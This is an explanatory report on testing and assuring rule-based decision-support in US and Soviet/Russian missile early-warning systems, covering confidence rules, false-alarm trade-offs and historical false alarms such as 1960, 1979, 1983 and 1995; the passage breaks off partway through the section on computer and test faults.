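# Testing and Assurance of Rule-Based Decision-Support Systems in Military Early Warning

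## What is a rule-based early-warning system, and what does it mean to assure one?

A missile early-warning system is the set of satellites, radars, computers and command posts a country uses to try to detect, within minutes, whether anyone has fired missiles at it. The United States and the Soviet Union built theirs during the Cold War, and the United States and Russia still run the successors. Most incoming signals are harmless, so the daily work is separating them from possible threats. People do some of this by judgement, but much of it follows rules written in advance into software, alert procedures and duty officers' checklists.

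A rule-based system is software or a procedure whose output follows from explicit if-then rules written by people, such as "If the predicted impact area touches North America, call a conference." Anyone can read, dispute and test a single rule. It is harder to determine whether a whole set of rules will produce sensible output in a situation nobody planned for. Assurance is the work of answering that question with evidence.

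The most detailed public evidence on the US system is more than forty years old. Hart and Goldwater (1980) described the chain for the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, after two false alerts that June. Marsh (1985) gave a time in minutes for each step in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. Both works describe the Cold War arrangement, so most of the account that follows is in the past tense.

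### From launch to conference

Satellites were the first to detect a launch, by picking up the strong infrared radiation from the burning rocket motor. The satellite relayed its signal to a ground station, where a computer analysed it, showed the result to an operator and generated a message for the command posts. According to Marsh, a quick-look report came within 30 seconds of launch, and a fuller report with the launch point and direction came within two minutes. Labelling the event a threat or no threat took about another half minute.

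Ground radar came next. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, with stations in Greenland, England and Alaska, covered the polar route of intercontinental missiles. A newer type of radar, Pave Paws, covered the sea approaches, from which submarines might fire. A radar tracks a physical object whether or not it is hot, so a patch of reflected sunlight that resembles a rocket plume in the infrared should leave no radar track. Dual phenomenology means requiring two sensors that rely on different physical effects, such as infrared and radar, to agree before anyone believes a warning. Hart and Goldwater called it a fundamental design feature of the system. But it delays confirmation, and Marsh put the wait for the second detection at three to seven minutes.

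The data then went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning command, under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO), the computer system there had 84 machines and over 10 million software instructions. One segment handled every message in and out, another processed and displayed the warning data, and a third tracked objects in orbit.

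Three other command posts also received warning data: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its alternate in Maryland. The satellites and Pave Paws sent data directly to all four posts, while every other sensor sent data only to NORAD, which passed on its results. A duty officer at SAC therefore had two displays for submarine-launched attacks, one fed directly by the sensors and one by NORAD. In June 1980, a mismatch between the two displays helped officers dismiss a false alarm.

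Marsh writes that the staff inside Cheyenne Mountain also checked warnings themselves. The Missile Warning Center called the sensor sites to confirm that they had reported a launch. The Space Center compared the object with the more than 4,000 already in orbit, the Solar Center reported activity on the sun, and the Intelligence Center passed on anything it knew, such as a scheduled Soviet test. NORAD's commander combined all this into one assessment.

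A possible warning could be assessed at three levels of conference. Duty officers at the four posts first evaluated it in a missile display conference, which NORAD's commander ended by judging whether a threat was present. If he thought a threat possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could start protective measures such as readying aircraft for takeoff. The third level, the missile attack conference, brought in the president. In the appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) knew of no case in which the United States had held one.

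All of this had to happen during the missile's flight. The decision time was what was left, from a credible warning to the last moment at which the forces could still carry out a launch order. Marsh calculated that the president would have between 14 and 21 minutes for an intercontinental missile, depending on how quickly the radar confirmed the launch and how long the launch procedure took. For a missile from a submarine about a thousand miles offshore, she calculated between zero and three minutes.

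### Where the fixed rules act

The first rule in the chain compared the infrared signature of each event with signatures recorded from earlier Soviet launches, and an event that came close enough went forward for evaluation. The public accounts do not include the threshold for a match, which matters a great deal because other things in the atmosphere and on the ground produce similar infrared readings.

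A rule can also depend on where a missile is heading. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. Odom (1980) reported in a White House memorandum, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, that the "fan" of one track, the range of places where the missile might come down, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. At that point NORAD and the Pentagon's command center convened a threat assessment conference. The memorandum quotes no rule, but the sequence fits one that requires a conference whenever the fan touches defended territory.

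*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines a later document that makes this kind of boundary explicit, a redacted 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the command now responsible for the nuclear forces. The instruction counts a missile event as a missile threat if it could threaten North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, US forces or allies. It also grades a system's sensor coverage as red if it covers less than 25 percent of the threat area, yellow from 25 to 75 percent, and green above 75 percent.

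The system also needs rules for correlating reports from different sensors. When several satellites reported the same launch, the computers tried to merge the reports into one message. But a satellite and a radar observe a launch from different positions, and Marsh notes that if they placed it in different spots, the system might display two launches instead of one. Someone has to decide in advance how far apart two reports can be and still count as one missile.

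The simplest rule was one that a person followed. Until June 1980, the duty officer at SAC had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker force upon any indication of missile attack. After the false alerts, SAC changed the instructions so that, under most conditions, he first had to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's version. An officer who alerts the crews upon any indication of attack is executing an if-then rule in much the way a computer would, even though, as Hart and Goldwater stress, trained people evaluate the data at every step and only they can order any action. The two senators recognised the difficulty and asked whether anyone could write checklists for every possible scenario, and whether the training struck the right balance between checklist and judgement.

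### Two out of three

NORAD also attached a degree of confidence to its assessment. In Marsh's account, the commander reported high confidence when more than one family of sensors confirmed the threat, and a high-confidence report led to a missile attack conference. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading researcher on nuclear command, gave a somewhat different version in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*, which Barrett and colleagues quote. He wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence (the general estimate of how likely an attack was at the time). Positive indications from any two of the three justified high confidence.

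This is a rule in the strict sense. Let S, R and I stand for satellites, radar and intelligence, each equal to 1 if positive and 0 if not. Confidence is high when S + R + I ≥ 2. Four of the eight possible combinations of inputs give high confidence, and anyone can work out the answer without knowing anything about missiles.

The same formula, unedited, requires less sensor evidence in a crisis. In quiet times I, the intelligence input, is 0, so the satellites and the radar must both be positive. In a severe crisis I is already 1, so a positive from either sensor is enough. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each sensor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false positive in a given hour, and the two err independently, both will err together about once in a million hours. At least one will err about once in 500 hours, some 2,000 times as often.

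Blair also reported that NORAD came to treat an unexplained sensor outage during a nuclear crisis as a positive indication of attack, because it worried that sabotage or jamming might be the cause. A radar that had broken down would then count the same as one that had detected a missile.

An attack is more likely in a crisis, so it makes sense for a rule like this to require less further evidence then. Barrett and colleagues compare the role of intelligence to a prior probability that later sensor data updates. But the rule gives every vote the same weight, so a vague sense of alarm in Washington would count as much as a firm report of missiles being fuelled or a satellite detection.

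It is uncertain how literally to take the formula, because it rests on Blair's research rather than a released text of the procedure, and his phrase "in effect" suggests that he was summarising practice. Elsewhere in the same appendix, Barrett and colleagues say that under normal conditions high confidence required confirmation from more than one ground radar system, which is stricter than either Blair's version or Marsh's. These may be paraphrases of one procedure, or accounts of different years. There is better support for the claim that a crisis loosens the requirements, since the 2011 instruction has a small parallel in warning for regional commands. An operator there must take two separate actions to release a missile report in peacetime, and Hayes notes that the site commander may cut this to one in a crisis or war. For Russia, the writings that Barrett and colleagues cite suggest that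 the satellite signal may matter less than usual in a crisis, and that radar data alone can support an attack signal, though possibly under stricter criteria.

### Why fewer false alarms mean more misses

A false alarm is a warning of attack when there is none. A miss is a failure to warn of a real attack, as when the computer classifies the plumes of launched missiles as sunlight. NORAD used a narrower definition of false alarm, which Marsh adopts. It covered only displays showing missiles heading for defended territory and excluded the many routine events that staff resolved. Other researchers counted conferences instead, so published totals can differ widely even if every count is correct.

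Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed launches. Suppose the software scores every infrared event by how closely it resembles a missile. To use invented numbers, harmless events average 0 and real launches average 3, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the software reports a launch whenever the score exceeds 1.5, about 7 percent of harmless events cause false alarms and about 7 percent of launches go unreported. Raising the threshold to 2.5 cuts false alarms to 0.6 percent of harmless events but increases misses to 31 percent of launches. Because the curves overlap, every threshold produces some of both errors.

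Marsh describes the same conflict in launch decisions. Her Type I error is failing to retaliate under attack and her Type II error is retaliating when there is no attack, which reverses the usual statistical labels. She says that one cannot lower the probability of either error without raising the other, which is true for a given set of sensors and a given amount of time. With a better sensor, readings from attacks and non-attacks overlap less, so both probabilities can fall.

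A second sensor adds information, but requiring both sensors to detect a launch has drawbacks. If infrared and radar each independently miss 1 percent of launches, a rule that requires both will miss about 2 percent. Waiting for the radar also reduces the time left to decide, and a submarine-launched missile may leave too little time to wait.

The US military sets the balance differently for different users, depending on which error it judges worse. In the 2011 instruction, it puts speed ahead of certainty for regional commanders, who may have very little time to get troops under cover, and openly accepts more false reports. For strategic warning to the president, it requires "unambiguous" information. Yet the same infrared satellites serve both, and Hayes points out that, according to the instruction itself, the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

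### What there is to assure

Software engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification and whether its rules are consistent and complete. Validation means checking whether the specification and the rules are right for the real task. *Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993), a survey of the field, repeats the usual slogan that verification is building the system right and validation is building the right system.

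Reasonable people can agree on every fact about how a rule performed and still disagree about whether it is valid, as SAC's old instruction to its duty officer shows. To verify the instruction, one would check that an indication of attack on the display leads to an alert of the crews, as it did in June 1980. To validate it, one would have to decide whether any indication at all should have that effect, even one that the direct sensor display contradicts. SAC evidently decided that it should not, at least under most conditions. Hart and Goldwater nevertheless defended the alert as prudent, because bombers have only a few minutes to escape.

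O'Keefe and O'Leary's survey covers expert systems, which are rule-based programs meant to reproduce the judgement of human specialists, with the rules stored separately from the program that applies them. In early warning, an expert system might hold what the Solar Center's staff know about when sunlight looks like a missile plume. O'Keefe and O'Leary argue that an expert system is both software and a model of somebody's knowledge. The model can be wrong even if the software has no bugs. A library of missile signatures can be wrong in the same way, because it is a model of what enemy missiles look like, based on the launches observed so far.

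A learned component is a part whose behaviour developers fit to data instead of writing as rules. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes missile-warning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses machine learning to estimate whether an object is likely to be a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. A rule-based version would contain a written speed threshold that a reviewer could question, whereas the learned version's boundary depends on numbers set during training.

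Both kinds of component have to cope with unanticipated inputs, which are signals or combinations of signals that the designers did not foresee and the tests did not include. One example would be a missile on a trajectory that no country has flown before. Another might be a familiar kind of debris that reaches the radar at an odd angle while a satellite is out of service. GAO auditors thought that erroneous launch indications could recur because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

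An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One claim in such a case might be that no single faulty part in NORAD's communications equipment can put a false missile count on SAC's display. The evidence could include the error-checking programs that NORAD added after June 1980 and the new display that let its staff see what they were sending out. The case would also have to cover what happens if a checking program and the equipment share a fault.

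### What the public can know

Much of the information needed to judge the present US system is secret. Hart and Goldwater prepared a classified version of their report alongside the public one. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment Ground-Based Radars* (2016) became public, with redactions, in March 2018 after a private requester sought it under the Freedom of Information Act. Censors removed from the 2011 instruction the ten measures the military uses to score the performance of its regional warning. The public record consists of congressional investigations, audits, partly redacted documents, academic theses and models, and the work of researchers such as Blair who knew the system from inside.

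That record describes the system's structure well but gives little current detail. The 2011 instruction still describes dual phenomenology and a chain that runs from detection, through discrimination (sorting threatening events from harmless ones), to notification of the command centers. By then, the system had new infrared satellites and upgraded radars at several of the old sites. The instruction also refers to "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences, while the older sources use the names from the 1980s. Hayes warns that the instruction may itself be out of date, and he finds no current public figures for how many events the system detects and dismisses each day.

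Descriptions of the systems in 2026 are even less detailed. Agahi calls the existing warning systems semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the incoming data. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) treats the integration of AI as a matter of "prospects". Hayes presumes that various AI applications already supplement the system but names none.

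Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported in September that the Pentagon had asked industry for AI to reduce the confusion of missile defense. According to InternetUA's *Пентагон хоче ШІ для ППО, який аналізуватиме ракети й дрони* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of that article, the software should combine radar, satellite, video and intelligence data into one continuously updated picture and issue warnings with a stated level of confidence. New data must appear on the operator's screen within five seconds, and preferably within two. The Pentagon is seeking this system mainly to help air and missile defense crews, and the request is not evidence that a learned component already assigns confidence to a strategic warning.

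## Which real-world signals have been mistaken for an attack?

On at least six occasions between 1960 and 1995, working sensors picked up something real and a warning system treated it as a possible attack. The causes were the Moon, a solar flare, a falling rocket body, a Soviet training launch, sunlight on clouds and a research rocket. The evidence is uneven because a government audit covers the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, while the Soviet and Russian cases rest mainly on memoirs, interviews and outside reconstruction. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, calls documentary evidence on Soviet accidents "virtually nonexistent", though he is fairly confident that the most serious ones are known.

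### The Moon and the Sun

On 5 October 1960, the new early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising Moon, and its computers reported missiles. The radar calculated an object's distance from the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. Its designers had planned for missiles up to about 3,000 miles away, whose echoes return within about three hundredths of a second, and had assumed that nothing farther away would return an echo strong enough to matter. An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds. By then the radar had sent many more pulses, so the computers could match the Moon's echo to a recent pulse and calculate a far shorter distance.

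Officers at NORAD doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. Engineers later changed the processing to reject lunar echoes. The story is known mostly from journalists and historians, and some details, such as a computed 99.9 percent certainty of attack, are best treated as anecdote.

The 1967 alarm came from radio interference rather than a missile report. *The May 1967 Great Storm and Radio Disruption Event* (Knipp et al., 2016) reconstructs it from records and the recollections of retired Air Force officers. On 23 May, a large solar flare gave off intense radio noise that disrupted the early-warning radars in Greenland, Alaska and England. The noise looked like jamming to the operators. Commanders regarded jamming of these radars as a potential act of war, and the Air Force began readying aircraft. Forecasters in a young military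 solar-observation service explained the interference in time, and the aircraft stayed on the ground. The Air Force then strengthened its solar forecasting. Knipp and colleagues believe the storm could have had far graver consequences without the forecasters, but that is a judgement about decisions nobody had to make.

Soviet radars apparently had the same trouble. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a translated list on the website GlobalSecurity.org, reports that solar noise set off warnings at a radar near Riga in April 1980 and at the Sevastopol and Balkhash radars in December 1982. It attributes an August 1981 false alarm to a satellite whose remote-sensing equipment was switched on as it crossed a radar's field of view. The list gives no usable references, so these entries are unconfirmed leads. If they are right, natural interference blinded several radars at once on more than one occasion.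 That matters because, according to Blair, NORAD treated an unexplained sensor outage during a crisis as a sign of attack.

### A falling rocket and a training launch

On 3 October 1979, a US radar built to detect submarine-launched missiles picked up an old rocket body in a low orbit, close to falling back to Earth. According to GAO, the radar generated a false report of a launch and an impact. A radar tracks only a short stretch of an object's path, and a computer extends that stretch in both directions to estimate where the object came from and where it will land. For most satellites, the extended path never meets the ground, but a rocket body about to leave orbit is harder to distinguish from a missile because it is falling to Earth.

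The obvious check was to compare the object with NORAD's catalogue of objects in orbit, but the catalogue was less precise than NORAD had wanted. GAO found that the computers lacked the capacity to run the high-accuracy tracking calculations for every object, so NORAD used less accurate ones for most of them. GAO does not connect this with the October alarm, but the lower accuracy would have made such a comparison harder, especially for an object whose orbit was changing quickly as it met more air.

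The alarm of 15 March 1980 occurred during a Soviet training exercise off the Kuril Islands, when the fan of possible impact points for one of the four missiles reached North America. A fan is wide early in a flight because nobody yet knows when the motor will stop, and a few more seconds of thrust can carry a missile hundreds of miles further. The calculation was therefore reasonable. The problem was a rule that gave weight to the outer edge of the fan when the most likely explanation was an ordinary test.

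A similar rule may have caused a false alarm in the Soviet Union two years earlier. In July 1978, according to *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, the radar center near Irkutsk tracked a Chinese missile on its way to a test range in the Taklamakan Desert, and the software issued an attack warning, then corrected itself 25 seconds later. The programmers had simplified the outline of the protected territory to save computer memory, so it did not match the real border.

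Both American alarms led to a threat assessment conference but went no further. GAO does not record why the participants stood down. In March, further tracking would have narrowed the fan until it no longer touched North America.

The audit is also inconsistent about the radar involved. On one page, Mt. Hebo, in Oregon, is the radar that picked up the rocket body in October 1979. On the next, it is the source of "the March 15 false alert". The October attribution is more likely correct, because it is part of a specific description of what the radar detected, while the entry for March doesn't mention a sensor. The phrase "false alert" also fits a misread rocket body better than four genuine launches. Still, the radar could have played some part in both events, and the audit alone is not enough to determine whether it did.

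By 1981 a Pave Paws radar in California had replaced the FSS-7 at Mt. Hebo, a type of radar with a poor reputation. GAO quotes the Air Force's Inspector General, who had reviewed nine purchases of sensors and command centers and judged two of them failures, including the FSS-7. He found no primary cause for its poor performance. A better radar would measure a missile's path more accurately, but it would still have to draw a fan around a missile whose motor was burning.

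### September 1983: sunlight on the clouds

American warning satellites look down on the Earth from high above the equator. The first Soviet system, called Oko ("eye"), viewed the American missile fields almost edge-on, so a rising missile would appear against black space just beyond the Earth's edge. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain that this was clever because few things in space resemble a rocket plume. The air also absorbs much of the sunlight reflected from the ground or low cloud, because that light has to travel through a lot of air to reach a satellite near the horizon.

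The choice of wavelength was also meant to reduce false alarms. Forden and colleagues believe that the sensors worked in the infrared, at 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres, where hot exhaust gases glow strongly and the cold atmosphere absorbs sunlight. But the atmosphere also absorbed the glow of the missile's plume. At 2.7 micrometres a sensor could not see the plume until the missile had climbed 10 to 15 kilometres, and at 4.3 micrometres not until 30 to 40 kilometres. The designers accepted losing part of the first minute of warning.

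Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, describes satellites that swung between about 600 and 39,700 kilometres above the Earth twice a day. Each had the right view of the missile fields for about six hours, so four could just cover a full day. Seven were working in September 1983, which gives an average of 1.75 satellites watching at any moment. (Forden and colleagues put the low and high points at 1,200 and roughly 32,000 kilometres. A satellite on that orbit would circle the Earth in about nine and a half hours, not the twelve they also give, so Podvig's figures are the better ones.)

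According to Podvig, the designers wanted several satellites to watch the same area partly so that direct sunlight, or sunlight reflected off clouds, would be less likely to blind all of them at once.

Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September, one of the satellites, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit. Forden and colleagues calculated that a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have pointed at the Sun. They suggest that scattered high clouds above the base acted as mirrors. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the equinox the Sun, clouds and satellite could line up so that light glanced off the cloud tops straight into the sensor. High clouds also lie above most of the air that would have absorbed the light. The satellite's shallow viewing angle had been chosen to keep sunlight out of the sensor, but in this alignment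 it let in far more than usual.

The three authors call this a guess, and they had no weather record to prove that the clouds were there. But it fits the little that has emerged from the official inquiry. According to Podvig, a high-level commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. RFE/RL reports that a program meant to filter out such reflections had failed. So the programmers had written a rule for sunlight on clouds, but it did not cope with sunlight this bright or from this angle.

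### What Petrov did, and why

The computer at Serpukhov-15, the satellite control center south of Moscow, reported one launch and then several more, and the warning on the display then changed to "missile attack". Forden and colleagues count five launches in total. The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes*, which draws on a later interview with the duty officer, reports five more after the first, for a total of six.

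The duty officer was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. Before he sent his assessment, the alarm had already gone automatically to the command center of the early-warning army, and Podvig thinks it probably reached the General Staff, although many retellings suggest that Petrov alone stood between the alarm and the Soviet leadership. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, and operators watching the satellite picture could see no missile. Petrov reported that the alarm was false less than five minutes after it began, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*.

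Petrov later gave several reasons. He thought a surprise attack unlikely even in that tense autumn, and he expected a real one to involve far more than a handful of missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had raised false alarms before. He told the Washington Post, "I had a funny feeling in my gut." None of these reasons came from the detection software, and some were less reliable than others. The small number of missiles, for example, did not rule out a real attack, which could have begun with a small salvo intended to blind radars or kill leaders.

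Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) adds that ground radar had detected nothing, but this can hardly have helped Petrov in the first five minutes. By Forden and colleagues' figures, radar gave Soviet leaders perhaps 15 minutes of warning and the satellites extended this to about 30, so missiles from Montana would not have come into radar view until roughly a quarter of an hour after launch. Only then could the lack of radar detections confirm his judgement.

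PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a hostile account from a Moscow research institute, points out that Petrov said in some interviews that he was forbidden to use what the visual operators told him, and in others that their report helped him decide. This is a fair reason not to rely on any one version. The same article quotes a retired general, Vasily Lata, who says that the satellites were still in trial operation and outside the control loop. Podvig contradicts Lata by dating their formal acceptance for service to 1982 and by describing an alarm that moved automatically up the chain. However, people can distrust a system that is already in service, and Petrov and Lata agree that the users of this one did not trust it.

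### How close was it?

Chatham House holds that the alarm "could very easily have resulted in retaliation in the form of nuclear war", citing the distrust of the period and the high alert of both arsenals. Podvig reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, based on the Soviet launch procedure. The command posts of the early-warning army, the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff were above Petrov's center, and Podvig finds no sign that any of them was ready to accept the alarm as real.

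Even if they had accepted it, the next step would have been what Podvig calls a preliminary command. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The preliminary command, which the national leadership had to approve, connected the channels through which an order could pass. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Soviet planners had considered launching on warning alone and rejected it, because their radars' range was too short to give them enough time and they expected enough missiles to survive an attack to strike back.

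Podvig's argument is the stronger of the two because it is based on the steps that would have led to a launch, while the other rests on the general mood. But his evidence comes from interviews and from books by people who knew the system, rather than from released orders, and a preliminary command sent in error would have removed one of the main barriers to a mistaken launch. Podvig's emphasis has also changed. His 2000 article with Forden and Postol called the incident "all but disastrous", but by 2025 he thought its danger "somewhat exaggerated". On the present evidence, a Soviet launch that night was very unlikely, with or without Petrov.

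The alarm was serious enough for the commission to report to the minister of defense, and engineers later modified the hardware and software to filter out such reflections. In 1984 the Soviet Union also placed a warning satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic, where it viewed the missile fields from a different direction, so a reflection that dazzled one satellite would be unlikely to dazzle the other. Forden and colleagues present this as consistent with their explanation of the alarm, but it cannot have been purely a response to the alarm because, according to Podvig, the Soviet Union had registered that position in 1981 and planned to start using it in 1982. The extra satellite also covered for failures among the others, which broke down often.

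### January 1995: a research rocket

In the Norwegian case, American and Norwegian scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from the island of Andøya on the morning of 25 January 1995 to study the northern lights. It climbed toward the North Pole to a height of about 1,500 kilometres, passing through the view of a Russian early-warning radar on the Kola Peninsula.

Forden and colleagues compared the Black Brant's flight with that of a Trident, the American submarine-launched missile. The Black Brant dropped its first two stages too low for the radar to detect. The third stage also burned out below the radar's horizon, but momentum carried it up into view, where it trailed the rest of the rocket much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage then climbed at about the speed and height of a Trident powered by its second stage, and the nosecone came off at about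 the same point as a Trident's. They consider it nearly certain that the radar's computers had instructions to raise an alarm when they detected this pattern. Those instructions are not public.

The rocket matched a scenario that Russian planners had reason to worry about, even though a single missile heading away from Russia would be a strange way to attack. It crossed the path that land-based missiles would take from the main American fields to Moscow. A Trident missile there could have set off nuclear explosions high above the Earth to blind the radars before a larger strike.

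Norway had announced the launch of the Black Brant XII in advance. Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar operators, and perhaps not their command center either. The rocket was also much larger than anything launched from the site before, so earlier launches were a poor guide. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

Russia's satellites probably did much to calm the alarm, since they were watching the American missile fields and would have detected a large launch there. But the satellites could not rule out submarine launches from the Atlantic or Pacific. Forden and colleagues think this gap may explain later reports that Russian leaders followed the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near the top of its path, before ending the alert.

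How high the alarm went is still disputed. *Strategic Command and Control*, by the Federation of American Scientists, gives the usual version, in which radar operators alerted a duty general, who passed the warning to the highest level, which activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. The main support for this version is Yeltsin's own account in The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Used Hot Line to Track Path Of Missile*, where he says that he used the briefcase for the first time that day and that he and his generals tracked the rocket "from beginning to end".

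Podvig doubts the story. He reports that no disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed it, and that some evidence suggests officials showed Yeltsin the next day how the briefcase worked. The early news was unreliable in other ways. The Interfax agency first reported that Russian defenses had shot the rocket down, although Russia had none in the region, and withdrew the report about an hour later. Yeltsin also had a motive to look decisive. According to The Independent, the war in Chechnya was going badly and he was desperate to restore his authority. The newspaper saw no real danger to Russia or the world.

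Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". It also cites a former Russian diplomat who said that the alarm did reach the briefcase but officials soon recognised the mistake. Podvig's point about 1983 also applies here. At that stage, a conference of Russian leaders could at most have issued the preliminary command, and no account of the day claims that they did.

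### Facts that never reached the rules

In most of these cases, somebody already had the information needed to explain the signal. Astronomers could have given Thule the time of moonrise, solar forecasters were observing the flare in 1967, NORAD kept a catalogue of orbiting rocket bodies, and the Norwegian government had sent its letter. The signals were unanticipated only because nobody had built this knowledge into the rules or got it to the people on duty. The 1983 alarm is a partial exception, since the designers knew about reflections but apparently had not foreseen such an alignment.

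The GAO auditors remarked that no system can cover all exceptions, referring to alarms like those of October 1979 and March 1980. They thought the false alerts of November 1979, caused by test data, and June 1980, caused by a faulty component, were preventable. They were right that nobody can list every harmless thing a sensor might pick up, but some of the harmless things that had been left out were easy to find.

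Most of the repairs worked against only one kind of false signal. A filter for lunar echoes does not help with sunlight on clouds, and a second viewing angle will not identify a research rocket. Evidence from a different source helped in more cases, but only if the same cause could not mislead both sources. In 1967, three radars on two continents could not check one another because the same burst of solar noise reached them all. In 1983, radar could have exposed the satellites' error, but only after about a quarter of an hour. Soviet commanders could wait that long because their plans did not require them to launch before the first warheads landed.

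## How have computer faults and test procedures produced false warnings?

In November 1979 and June 1980, NORAD's computers sent American command posts warnings of large missile attacks although no sensor had detected anything. The evidence is much better than for the Soviet alarms, because two senators investigated, GAO auditors examined the repairs, and the government has since released memoranda that officials wrote within days of the events. But many of those officials were trying to reassure the president, and in 2012 the Air Force had still not released the fullest technical study, by a NORAD review board.

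### A system under construction

The computers belonged to the 427M system, an upgrade that NORAD began planning in 1966. GAO blamed its troubles mainly on unsuitable machines and divided management. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs told NORAD to use the military's standard command computers, which lacked the necessary capacity and were poorly suited to real-time work, where each signal must be processed as it arrives. As a result, NORAD put off 49 missile-warning requirements and used nearly a quarter of its software resources to make the standard programs run in real time. In 1975 eight contractors answered to four Air Force offices, only one of them at NORAD. The Air Force's Inspector General classed 427M, like the FSS-7 radar, as a failure.

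NORAD relied on 427M before programmers had finished it. Hart and Goldwater date its entry into service to 1979, but GAO did not expect it to reach initial operational capability, the first formal stage of readiness, until November 1981. NORAD had no separate system for testing new software. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, NORAD had recommended an isolated computer for testing, but the request failed for "lack of funds".

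### 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing the 427M computers with software that simulated a Soviet missile attack, and the simulated attack appeared on the live warning display. The system automatically sent the data to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain, as it would have done with a real warning. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded the memorandum in which Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter what happened in the next few minutes.

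NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles approaching from submarines. A later posting by the National Security Archive gives the total on the warning screens as 1,400. Brown wrote that NORAD staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. The same attack appeared at SAC and in the Pentagon's command center, but officers at both posts also received data directly from the sensors, and within 60 seconds they noticed that it did not match the display. Doubts arose at NORAD after about a minute. The satellites were working normally but had reported no launches, and the radars had detected no missiles from submarines.

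The Pentagon's deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference, and the officers in it judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes as the time between the appearance of the test data and NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. The figures may measure different things, since the officers could have reached their conclusion before NORAD formally reported its own.

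Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off. So had the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which the president could direct a nuclear war, but without the president or the Secretary of Defense aboard. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports instead that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown's account is more credible because he was reporting in secret, within two weeks of the incident, to a president who could easily have checked. The later version may also come from confusing November with the following June, when bomber crews did board their planes.

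### Why "wrong tape" is misleading

After Pentagon briefings, newspapers reported that a NORAD staff member had mistakenly loaded an exercise tape into a live computer. UPI (2019) still repeated this version forty years later.

Investigators never established the cause of the false warning. NORAD's review board, which worked much like the boards that investigate aircraft accidents, spent four months on it. In March 1980 Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force chief of staff that the board's tests had not replicated "the precise mode of failure" of a component called the Message Generator Recorder. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

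A test tape probably played some part, since the State Department told NATO allies that the system had mistakenly transmitted part of one. But if somebody had simply loaded the wrong tape, the board could have reproduced the false attack by loading it again. Blaming a wrongly loaded tape also suggests that one careless person was the whole problem. It does not explain why a test scenario could reach the live display, or why the staff could not see at once that it was a test.

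### Two more test failures in March

Brown's first remedy was a rule that nobody could connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating in advance and warning everyone concerned. He told Carter that this had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. Within four months, test data had entered the warning system as real twice more. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases.

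On 5 March, technicians were testing the western Pave Paws radar, which had not yet entered service. Two simulations ran correctly. In the next, the radar's computer reported a simulated target as real because of an error in correlation, the step that assigns incoming data to tracked objects. NORAD called a missile display conference about a minute later and dismissed the report. The staff had followed every directive and checklist, so the contractor had to change the software.

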